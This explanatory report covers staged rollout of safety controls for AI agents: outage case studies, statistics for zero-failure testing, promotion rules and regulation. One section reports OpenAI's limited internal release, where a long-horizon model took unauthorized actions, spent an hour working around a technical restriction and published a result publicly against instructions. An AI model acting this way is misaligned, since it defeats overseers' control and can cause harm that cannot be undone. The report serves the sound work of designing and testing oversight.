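A website was affected only if it used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a particular set of firewall rules. A staged switch-off would have revealed the fault early only if the first group included such a website. If 28% of customers have a vulnerable configuration, a random group of ten will include at least one of them 96% of the time. If only 1% have it, a random group of ten will include none of them 90% of the time, and engineers would need a group of 299 for a 95% chance of including one. Engineers can improve these odds by choosing a first group that covers known combinations of versions and settings.

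Seventeen days before Cloudflare's outage on 5 December, a different change had spread across the same network and caused a longer outage. Cloudflare had begun work on safer releases but hadn't finished it by 5 December. The company believes the finished work would have helped that day.

#### What Cloudflare changed

Cloudflare announced in 2026 that it had completed this work. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually through a system called Snapstone, which monitors the network's health and automatically reverses a change if problems appear. Some services run as separate copies for different groups of customers, and changes reach free customers first. If a server can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. If there is no usable old version, it fails open or closed, depending on what engineers chose for each case.

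Failing stale would also suit the database gate, since it avoids both stopping work and letting everything through. But if the unreadable update was meant to withdraw an employee's right to delete records, the last good configuration still grants it.

The evidence that these changes work is weak. Cloudflare argues that they would have prevented both outages, which is plausible, but it is easy to design changes that would have prevented failures already studied. The company also reports more than 50 releases of one service in seven days, which shows that engineers use the new process. But it doesn't report how many harmful changes the process has stopped, and its account is self-reported. A few months without an outage wouldn't show that the changes work either, because that could easily happen by chance.

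### Everything that can change a verdict

In both outages, one part of the system rolled out gradually while another went everywhere at once. A control's behaviour depends on its code, configuration and policy data, and on the version of any model it uses, so each of these needs a staged rollout.

| Part | In the database gate | How a change can skip the stages |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The program that receives commands and applies verdicts | A branch stays idle until later data call on it |
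| Configuration | The 0.7 threshold and the time limit for the judge | A central settings page updates every server |
| Policy data | The list of protected tables and of people who may delete records | The database copies a new rule everywhere at once |
| Model version | The language model that acts as judge | The provider replaces the model without changing its name |

A failure in an AI company's safety control had a similar trigger. On 27 February 2026, according to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change disrupted the safety filtering service that supports all of Google's Gemini models. The change sent certain requests down a software path that reduced the filter's capacity. Customers received errors for almost two hours, until engineers reversed the change and added servers. Google promised compulsory validation checks during future rollouts. Customers seem to have received errors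 rather than unfiltered answers, which suggests that the filter failed closed.

Companies can test policy data before releasing any of it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running a fixed set of old cases through the new policy and listing every case that it newly allows, denies or sends to review. For the database gate, a one-line change to the list of protected tables might let through 300 more of last month's commands, which would be hard to guess from reading the line. The old cases can't include situations that have never occurred, so companies still have to roll out the new policy gradually.

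Model versions are harder to stage if a provider decides when they change. The company can ask for a fixed version of the judge's model and run the replacement in shadow before switching. Shire and Kim's results with updated models are a good reason to insist on this, because the false-alarm rate sometimes multiplied even though the usual quality measure barely moved.

Staging each part separately doesn't test every combination. Google's new code was harmless with the old policy data, and the blank policy would presumably have been harmless to the old code. If four parts each have an old and a new version, there are 16 combinations. If the company changes one part at a time and finishes each rollout before starting the next, only five of them occur, and each one goes through the stages.

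The objection to staging is that it delays urgent fixes. Cloudflare used its instant system to respond quickly to threats, and a company that discovers a stolen password wants to cancel it everywhere immediately. Any staging rule therefore needs an exception for emergencies. But the tool that Cloudflare turned off wasn't hurting customers, so that change could have waited, even though the security fix that prompted it was urgent.

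### A limited internal release at OpenAI

The database gate judges one command at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with that approach that appeared only once staff began using a new model. OpenAI had trained the model to work alone for very long periods and gave it to a limited number of staff, under monitoring.

The model sometimes took actions that its users had not authorized, including working around technical restrictions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. Earlier models usually stopped at an obstacle, but the new one often kept trying, and in one case it got past a restriction after working on it for an hour. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually but together amounted to something nobody would have approved.

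OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it until the user has looked. It then reran the model in a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

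This is good evidence that limited use can reveal failures that tests miss, because the failures happened and OpenAI had little reason to invent them. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI gives no figures for the rerun and chose situations it already knew about. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because the reconstruction was imperfect. A few weeks without a serious incident could mean that the model now behaves well, or that the monitor is missing incidents. OpenAI also has an interest in concluding that releasing models in steps is the right policy.

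Restricting who could use the model did not contain its effects. During one internal evaluation, the model published a result on a public website, although it had been instructed to report the result only inside the company. When an agent can act on the outside world, a company needs to limit what the agent can reach as well as who can use it.

### Rollback

A company can accept some risk of a fault in a limited trial if it can quickly roll back the change that introduced it. The value of rollback depends on how far the fault has already spread and how long it takes to restore the previous version.

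| Incident | Time to spread | Engineers alerted or at work | Service restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Seconds | Within 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | About 1 minute | 3 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Gemini safety filter, February 2026 | Not reported | 17 minutes | 1 hour 58 minutes |

The three-hour figure comes from Google's preliminary report (2025), and some products took longer. In the two cases where we know how fast the change spread, it was everywhere before anyone could react, so even a perfect rollback could have shortened the outage but not prevented it. If Cloudflare had sent its change to 1% of traffic first and waited half an hour, the same 25-minute outage would have affected at most 1% of traffic.

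#### Triggers

A rollback trigger is a measurement with a limit that engineers set in advance. Crashes and error messages are easy to use as triggers, and they alerted the engineers in these incidents. But a gate that has begun to allow everything causes neither, and monitoring that covers only speed and errors might show it as healthier than before.

A sudden absence of holds could trigger a switch back to the old gate, but in a small trial it takes longer to tell a fault from chance. In full production, a working gate would have only a 5% chance of going 16 minutes without a hold. With a tenth of the traffic, it would take 2 hours and 40 minutes without a hold to reach the same 5%. The company can shorten the wait by planting a bad command every few minutes, again with a block that stops it from running, and switching back if the new gate allows the command.

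The system that monitors for triggers has to keep working during the failure. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice of the June outage because the outage had disabled the service that publishes such notices. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

#### Rehearsal

A rehearsal can cover too few cases, as Cloudflare's killswitch shows. It had worked for years on other kinds of rule, but that gave no assurance that it would work on this one. Cloudflare has since built backup access to 18 important services for emergencies, and more than 200 employees practised using it on 7 April 2026.

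A fallback can also fail because the system around it has changed since the last test. Google Cloud describes a power cut at a British data centre on 20 October 2026. Six days earlier, staff had found a problem during a routine generator test and disconnected one of the two power feeds for repairs. When a cable fault cut the other feed, the device that should have started the generators detected voltage on the far side of the open switch and registered the site as having power. Its backup ran the same program. The batteries ran down within minutes, and the disruption lasted about six hours. Staff at the site now practise the emergency procedure twice in every shift.

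For the database gate, a rehearsal would need to cover commands that are waiting for the reviewer when the company switches back. The old gate may not recognize the new gate's "waiting" mark, and might run them all. The company may also have changed its policy data since the old gate last ran, so switching back would combine old code with new data, which may never have gone through any stage together. Engineers can check for these problems by switching back on a quiet morning during the trial and watching what happens to twenty harmless commands left in the queue.

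Recovery can create a load that never occurs in normal operation, as it did in Google's larger regions. Service Control lacked the usual precaution, which is to make each program wait a random time that grows with each retry, so that thousands of them don't retry at the same time.

#### Harm that rollback can't undo

Returning to the old gate doesn't restore the records that the new one let the agent delete. Nor could OpenAI undo the publication of a result by its model. It quickly withdrew the result, but others working on the same problem had already seen it. Several built on it, and a series of later record-setting entries cited it. The result was harmless, a faster method of training a small language model, but if the model had published customer records, OpenAI could not have recalled those either.

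A company can sometimes make an action reversible before letting a new control decide on it. The agent could mark records as deleted and have a separate job erase them after 30 days, or its emails could be held for ten minutes before they are sent. A rollback can then undo the action if someone notices the fault before the delay ends. Some actions can't wait, such as a robot's movement near a person or an urgent payment to an outside account. For those, a rollback protects only people the fault hasn't reached yet, so it makes sense to keep the older control or a human reviewer alongside the new control, even after the new control has taken over everything else.

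## How long should each stage run, and what should decide promotion?

Promotion is the decision to move a control to the next stage. The simplest rule is to wait for a period without failures, such as thirty days in shadow. That period is stronger evidence if the control had many chances to fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a control fails on each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

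(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a gate catches all of 300 planted commands, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate for commands of that kind at about 1%. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence here means a system with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound.

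Wu's observer ran in shadow for 26 days without an alarm. If each day counts as one trial, the exact 95% upper bound on the share of days with a false alarm is 1 − 0.05^(1/26), or 10.9%. The record is therefore consistent with a false alarm every nine days, or about 40 a year.

Even that bound is too low if the days aren't independent. The observer read much the same sources every day, so one clean day made the next more likely. If whole weeks tend to be good or bad together, 26 days count as only about four trials, and the bound rises to 53%. Other faults appear only at certain times of the year. If a database gate mishandles the year-end clean-up of accounts, a clean record from January to November won't reveal it.

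Engineers also need to fix the number of trials in advance for the calculation to be valid. A gate with a miss rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of catching all 300 planted commands. If the team can restart after each failure, the chance of passing within ten attempts is about 40%. Continuing the count after a miss is better than restarting. With one miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 4.7/n, so the team needs about 470 commands in total to support the same 1% claim.

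### Why waiting can't rule out rare failures

At the invented company, 20 of the agent's 10,000 daily commands should not run. The table shows how long the company would have to wait for enough real bad commands, assuming that the gate misses none and that someone would notice a miss.

| Claimed upper bound on the miss rate | Bad commands needed | Wait at 20 a day | Wait at 1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
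| 10% | 30 | 2 days | 1 month |
| 1% | 300 | 15 days | 10 months |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 months | 8 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 4 years | 82 years |

The last row covers the sort of claim that people make for a stack of controls, that their joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, it takes 300 million actions to see 30,000 harmful ones. In limited production with a tenth of the traffic, every period in the table is ten times as long.

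Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

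Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report figures from testing a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

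Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no prior belief about a system, a time t₀ without failure implies a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) that the system will run for a further time t without failure. It therefore has an even chance of lasting another t₀. By this formula, a system that has run for 26 days without failure has a 7% chance of running for the next year without one.

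Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence that self-driving cars are safe, because it would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is at least that safe would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

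### Planted commands and their realism

These limits on what testing can prove depend on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their work and object to readers who credit them with a fixed numerical limit.

Butler and Finelli describe one favourable case, a system that seldom receives inputs but can be tested quickly. If real inputs arrive once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their aviation target takes 16 days of testing. They don't expect this to help with flight control, which processes ten or more inputs a second. They also point out that such systems usually need longer for each input, and that someone has to check the answers.

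A control against rare harmful actions is close to the favourable case. Bad commands might reach the database gate only once a day, but if the judge takes a second per command, it can score 30,000 planted ones in under nine hours, and the testers already know the right answer for each. Planted commands and injected faults are therefore the only practical way to measure a very low miss rate.

Littlewood and Strigini write that with fast computers, the number of tests matters less than whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer is right. The test inputs also need the same statistical mix as real ones. Suppose the planted commands represent only the kinds that make up 95% of real bad commands, and the gate misses all of the other 5%. The gate could catch all 30,000 planted commands, suggesting a miss rate below 0.01%, while its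 real miss rate was 5%. Catching about 60 planted commands would have been enough to support a 5% claim.

To cover more kinds of bad commands, the company can take planted commands from its shadow logs and published incidents, and ask people who have never seen the gate's rules to write others. It can then compare the gate's performance on planted commands with its performance on real bad ones. If the gate misses 1% of the planted commands but 3 of the first 20 real ones, the planted set is almost certainly too easy, because a true miss rate of 1% would produce at least 3 misses in 20 only about one time in 1,000. Injected faults need the same scrutiny, because switching the judge off doesn't show what happens when it answers slowly.

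### Counting what the company already knows

The rule of three does not account for anything engineers knew before the trial, such as good laboratory results or a gate simple enough for them to verify most of its code. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence through a prior, a probability distribution over failure rates that the trial results then update. But few people can justify a whole distribution, and when a trial has no failures, the answer depends largely on the details of the prior.

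Zhao and colleagues ask for less. The engineers choose an ambitious goal ε for the failure rate and state their confidence θ that the system already meets it. They also state a floor below which no real system could go. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the claim. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

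θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worst case puts all the remaining doubt just above p, where a clean trial does least to rule it out.

Zhao and colleagues applied this formula to the claim that a self-driving car is as safe as a human driver, where the goal was a car a hundred times safer. The last column of the table shows the results of the same formula for the database gate, where the claim is a miss rate of at most 1% and the goal is 0.01%.

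| Evidence before the trial | Miles without a death | Bad commands without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None counted (classical method) | 275 million | 299 |
| 90% confidence that the system meets the goal | 69 million | 76 |
| 10% confidence that the system meets the goal | 476 million | 517 |

Strong prior evidence cuts the test to about a quarter of its classical length, while weak prior evidence makes it longer. The saving also depends on a clean record. To support a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers, with 43 deaths during the trial, the classical method needs about 5 billion miles, while Zhao and colleagues' method needs 79 billion, even with 90% confidence at the start. No clean record, however long, can support a claim stricter than the goal.

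The 90% then has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues would base it partly on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90%, the company would need eight similar earlier gates, all known to have met the goal, and hardly any company has such a record for controls on AI agents.

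Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining kinds of evidence helps only modestly. Their apparent disagreement with Zhao and colleagues, who include Strigini, is mostly a matter of scale. Cutting a test to a quarter of its length helps a company a lot if the test would otherwise take two weeks, but hardly at all if it would take a million years.

### A promotion rule for the database gate

The numbers in this rule are invented, but the calculations show what each condition would achieve. The company writes the rule before the trial begins, so nobody can fit it to the results. The rule also includes conditions that a gate would fail if it never acted, because Wu's observer met its promotion rules without detecting a live fault.

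The company sorts commands into five groups: edits to single records, bulk edits, deletions, exports, and changes to the database's structure. Every group has to appear in the shadow traffic, and every new branch of the gate's code has to run. The shadow stage lasts at least one calendar month so that it includes the month-end jobs. It misses the year-end jobs unless it runs in December, so engineers replay last December's commands and keep using the old gate for the year-end jobs the first time they come round.

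The gate must also have an acceptable miss rate in each group, because a gate can have a good average and still miss half of the bad deletions. Suppose the limit is 5% in every group, with 95% confidence in all five bounds together. Requiring 99% confidence for each group achieves this. Ninety planted commands per group with no misses would be enough, but a gate with a true miss rate of 1% in every group, well within the limit, would have only about a 1% chance of passing all five. With 300 commands per group (1,500 in total) and up to six misses allowed in each, the confidence is the same, and the same gate passes all five groups about 85% of the time.

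Priye and colleagues give exact numbers for this kind of planning. For a control with a true error rate of 5% and a limit of 10%, an 80% chance of certification takes 179 examples if there is one group, and 287 examples in each group if there are five. The number per group rises slowly, but the total rises from 179 to 1,435. The company could save labels by merging groups, and in one of Priye and colleagues' datasets, forbidding merges across meaningful categories reduced the share of traffic that they could certify by 17 to 25 percentage points. That loss is worth accepting for the database gate, because a bound on edits and deletions together could still allow a high error rate on deletions.

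Limited production is mainly meant to show how people react, so its length should depend on the number of holds. With a tenth of the traffic, the new gate holds about nine commands a day, or 180 in twenty working days. If employees try to get around 2% of holds, there is a 97% chance of at least one attempt in that time. If the engineers look properly and find no attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.7% on the share of holds that employees try to get around.

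Before each promotion, the engineers switch back to the old gate and confirm that commands already in the queue stay there. Then one named person decides whether to promote. This person should come from outside the team that built the gate and have the authority to refuse. The decision goes into a short record, along with the evidence, the untested conditions, and the risk the company is accepting.

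Some events should send the gate back:

| Event | What the company does |
|---|---|
| The provider updates the judge's model | Reruns the planted commands, then returns the new version to shadow |
| Someone changes the threshold or the policy data | Replays old cases, then returns to limited production |
| The agent gets a new tool, or a new team starts to use it | Returns to shadow for that tool or team |
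| A planted command that the gate should hold gets past it | Returns to the old gate until engineers find the cause |
| A real bad command causes serious damage | Returns to the old gate, and to the laboratory |
| Monitoring stops for a day | Extends the stage by a day |

The model update is the event most likely to cause an argument, because the new version will usually be better. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra testing a new version of a car needs after the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death. It needs none if engineers are certain that the new version is at least as safe, another 19 million miles if they are 99% confident, and about 170 million if they are 80% confident. The last figure is more than the old version needed in the first place, because the calculation gives the new version no credit for meeting the design goal directly. These figures come from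 a deliberately pessimistic method and won't transfer to a gate, but they show that a small doubt about an update can add a lot of testing.

An agent that keeps a memory between sessions can also change without an update, so the company should rerun the planted commands every month, even if none of the events in the table has occurred.

### The costs of waiting

A good control protects nobody while it runs in shadow. If the company had no existing gate, 20 bad commands would run each day. If a new gate could stop 18 of them, keeping it in shadow for a 30-day month would allow 540 bad commands that it could have stopped.

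This is a strong argument for a shorter shadow stage when a company adds a control where there was none. A gate that can only hold commands can't let through anything that would otherwise have been stopped. Its dangers are blocked work and an overloaded reviewer, and a few days in shadow are enough to estimate both. The company could then enforce the gate's decisions on deletions first and keep everything else in shadow. The argument is much weaker when the new gate replaces one that works, because the old gate keeps protecting people during the trial. Early release also carries a risk. RAND warns that public anger after a crash by an immature self-driving car could halt the whole industry.

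The emergency route for urgent security fixes can have stages too. Suppose engineers send a fix to a tenth of the traffic for half an hour. About 62 commands pass through it, and if none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of commands that the fix breaks. That is poor evidence about rare faults, but the trial would expose a fix that breaks everything. The emergency version should expire after a week unless it has passed the ordinary stages, or the company will start using the emergency route for everything. Changes that only tighten a control or switch something off should also go through stages, because Cloudflare's outage in December 2025 began with a change of that kind.

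Controls can also stay in shadow indefinitely. People get into trouble for a promotion that goes wrong but seldom for an extension, and a manager who wants proof that rare failures are impossible can always ask for another month. But each extra month adds less evidence. Thirty clean days give an upper bound of about 10% on the share of bad days, another thirty lower it to about 5%, and halving it again takes sixty more.

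The company can set a date by which the named person has to promote the gate, withdraw it, or extend the trial to collect a specific piece of missing evidence. A deadline pushes people towards promotion on weak evidence, so withdrawal has to be a real option, and the decision record has to state the bound that the evidence supports, even if it is embarrassing. Littlewood and Strigini take a similar view of systems that can't meet a strict requirement before use. They think society can choose a less strict requirement for the early years, but should treat this as a decision about acceptable risk and not overstate the technical evidence to justify it.

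### What official texts ask for

Statement 35 of Australia's AI technical standard for government agencies requires them to roll systems out in phases, and suggests splitting traffic between the old and new versions or starting with a subset of users. Agencies must also verify that the whole system is ready, including code, model and data, and should typically record the reason for each deployment or update. The same criterion covers automatic model updates, including whether the agency can turn them off. The standard sets no minimum durations, sample sizes or error limits, so an agency could apparently comply with a one-hour first phase.

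An international scientific meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing AI agents. Under one of them, validated deployment, release criteria become stricter as an agent gets more autonomy, more capabilities or a more sensitive task. The criteria also have to cover updates and withdrawal, and the deploying organisation decides when to expand or restrict the agent's autonomy. This matches sending a control back a stage, but the principles are non-binding guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, calls for an explicit decision on whether to deploy, with a review of minimum performance and risk thresholds.

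The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 60 regulates tests of high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. The article requires registration, the consent of participants and plans for withdrawal. As adopted in 2024, it also limits each test to six months, which the provider can extend once by up to six months if it explains the need. High-risk systems include those that companies use for hiring or credit decisions, so a gate on a customer database may well fall outside the article. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
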